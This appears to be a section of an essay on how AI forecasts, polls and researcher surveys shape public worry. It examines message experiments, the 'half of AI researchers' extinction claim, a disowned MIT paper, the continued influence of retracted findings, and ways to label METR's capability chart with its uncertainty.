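The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested forecasts somewhat like those drawn from METR's chart. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their experiment on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast. All three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but earlier dates generally didn't worry them more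 than later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent about this result. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and later that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable. If so, a steep chart might increase concern by making an early date credible, but they didn't test that. They ran the survey in March 2024, when people had seen less of what AI could do.

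Messages about whether AI will be good or bad have had larger effects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements reduced polarisation because they had the most effect on people whose existing beliefs they contradicted.

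Changing people's answers was much easier than getting them to act. Almost 43% told Battiston and colleagues that they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered the share of people willing to sign by about three percentage points.

Warnings about catastrophe have a narrower effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. People remained much more concerned about current harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compared messages among 1,063 people and found that extinction was the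 weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

Some people are harder to persuade than others. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short texts about AI risk, none of which significantly changed their beliefs. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

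The Harvard study also shows how much depends on which number people quote. The audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could jump by 20 points when a few of them crossed a boundary. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 for this upward shift:

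(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The top line uses the share of upward moves that best fits the results, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. No other share would give a larger ratio. The ratio is strong evidence that opinions moved upwards, but no evidence that Soares is right about AI. Because there was no comparison group, it is also unclear how much of the shift came from the talk's arguments and how much from social pressure in a room where the speaker had just made his case.

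None of these experiments showed people a chart of AI capability, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of METR's chart. A single message typically moved answers by a few points, and forecasts of very different dates had similar effects. A chart that people see repeatedly and hear friends discuss could have a larger effect. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) describes a registered trial on how beliefs about AI progress affect what people decide to learn. The trial's design is still confidential to avoid influencing participants.

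### What polls show

Polls can measure how many people are worried about AI, but not which chart or event worried them. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on the subject, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, then counts how many mention AI. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported an earlier result, and *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* updated it. With 300 people in each survey, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 3 to 17 percentage points. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, so "the US public" in the titles is too strong. The update tentatively attributes the increase to faster AI progress and incidents involving rogue AI, which is possible, but the survey can't test it.

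The wording of a poll question can affect the answers more than a year of news does. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who agree with that statement may not think of AI when asked to name a possible cause of extinction.

Many people also worry about AI's effect on work. About two-thirds of the people in Battiston and colleagues' survey who read no statement expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026).

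It is harder to tell how concern has changed over time because, as Our World in Data points out, few surveys have asked Americans the same questions about AI over many years. Even a long series of surveys couldn't isolate the effect of METR's chart, because the chart became famous while people were also using better chatbots and reading about layoffs.

### "Half of AI researchers" and extinction

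The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction has itself become load-bearing evidence. It comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a California research group that invited about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those invited, 738 (17%) responded.

AI Impacts gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 10% for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Only the second version, which 162 people answered, supports the claim that half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

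The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was higher than the median for extinction from AI by any route. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts pointed this out and suggested that the gap could be due to chance, because the groups contained different people, or that mentioning a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

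In March 2023, a *New York Times* essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin brought the result to a wide audience. They wrote that a survey had questioned over 700 leading academics and researchers, and that half of those surveyed gave a 10% or greater chance of human extinction (or disempowerment) from AI. Readers would naturally assume that over 350 people had given that answer, but the number was closer to 80. Shorter versions of the claim mention only extinction, which leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

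Critics also objected that only 17% of the people invited had responded. If half of those respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, that half is 8.5% of everyone invited. The 83% who didn't respond could all have answered below 10% or all at or above it, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8.5% to 91.5%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the claim depends on respondents being typical of everyone invited.

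AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. In response to the worry about selection, Katja Grace and her co-authors explained that they had paid participants and said little in the invitation about the questions. That makes it less likely that people took part because they feared extinction, though they may still have differed in other ways from those who didn't take part. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 people answered the general version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was pulled up by a minority who gave very high probabilities. Across the different questions, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" is close to the top of the range.

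A larger sample can't show how accurate experts' probabilities are. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this is hard to know because experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI. Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction either. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the probability of extinction is 5% or 10%, though it is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, since even a 5% chance would be alarming.

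### The paper MIT disowned

Correcting a famous result is harder than criticising it. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper about scientists at a large company who had started using an AI tool to design materials. In an interview reproduced in AI Central's *Don't Trust the Science*, he said the tool had increased discoveries of new materials by 44%, patent filings by 39% and product prototypes by 17%. By AI Central's count, the paper had over 60 citations before any journal had published it. It was also cited by the European Central Bank and in the US Congress.

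In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It didn't explain what was wrong, citing student privacy. AI Central calls the whole study fabricated, which goes further than MIT's public statement.

The removal test implies that readers should return to what they believed before the paper, updated with what they have learned since, and discount reports and speeches that relied on it.

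People have difficulty returning to their earlier beliefs because they keep using information after learning that it was wrong. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Most people remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, such as the thick smoke. They did so less when the correction also offered another cause, such as arson.

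Corrections help. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies and found that corrections didn't fully remove the effect of false information, but the remaining effect was small on average. Other researchers have looked for cases in which a correction strengthens the false belief and rarely found any.

Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that critics should offer a replacement along with a correction. Someone who hears only that the "95% of AI pilots fail" report is unreliable has nothing to put in place of the number. It would help to add that a quarter of the organisations that had piloted custom tools reported success, and that 31% of companies' priority uses of AI had reached full production in ISG's survey. Newer measurements can also replace the result of METR's developer trial. Toner-Rodgers's paper is harder to correct this way, because no equally detailed study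 can take its place and being told that nobody knows is less satisfying than a figure of 44%.

Researchers can go on citing a paper long after its retraction. Jodi Schneider and her colleagues studied citations of one medical trial after a journal retracted it for falsified data. They could examine the context of 112 of these citations, and 107 didn't mention the retraction. A preprint is even easier to keep citing, since copies of it and news stories about it remain online and a withdrawal notice appears only on the preprint's own page.

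Some people overcorrect instead. AI Central's author concludes from the affair that readers should ignore all studies of AI and trust their own experience, and reports making about 70 songs in nine months with AI, after about 30 in 30 years without it. That may be a real gain for one musician, but the programmers in METR's first trial also trusted their own experience and were wrong about whether AI had sped them up. One untrustworthy paper justifies checking where a study's data came from, but it doesn't justify dismissing every study.

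### Stating uncertainty on the chart

Researchers sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear that people will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single number, some saw a number with a range, and others read only a general statement that the number might be higher or lower.

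People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty, so "between 5 and 66 hours" would probably reduce trust less than "this estimate is very uncertain". However, official unemployment figures usually have narrow ranges, and a range whose top is 13 times its bottom might reduce trust more. That larger drop would probably be appropriate for claims about one model's exact horizon.

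METR has published careful clarifications, but people who see a screenshot won't read them. Adams and colleagues found that journalists repeated a limitation from a press release more often when it was part of the main claim than when it was a separate caveat. The most important information should therefore be in the image, where cropping can't easily remove it.

| Change to the chart | Mistake it could prevent |
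|---|---|
| Title: "Software tasks AI completes half the time, by how long they take a person" | Reading the hours as time an AI works alone, or as a claim about all jobs |
| Label on a point: "12 hours (5 to 66)" | Quoting the estimate without its range |
| A second line for 80% success | Treating a coin flip as reliable performance |
| Shading above 16 hours, marked "too few long tasks" | Trusting estimates the tasks can't support |
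| A small linear version beside the log chart | Misjudging how many hours each step adds |
| Date and version of the task suite in a corner | Sharing an old chart as current |

The last change would also help with corrections, because someone who found a chart marked "January 2026, version 1.1" would at least know to look for a newer one.

These changes are reasonable guesses from research on other subjects, and they could make a chart too cluttered to share. METR could cheaply test whether relabelling helps by showing the current chart to one randomly chosen group and a relabelled chart to another, then asking both what the hours measure. If 40% answered correctly with the current chart and 50% with the relabelled one, about 385 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
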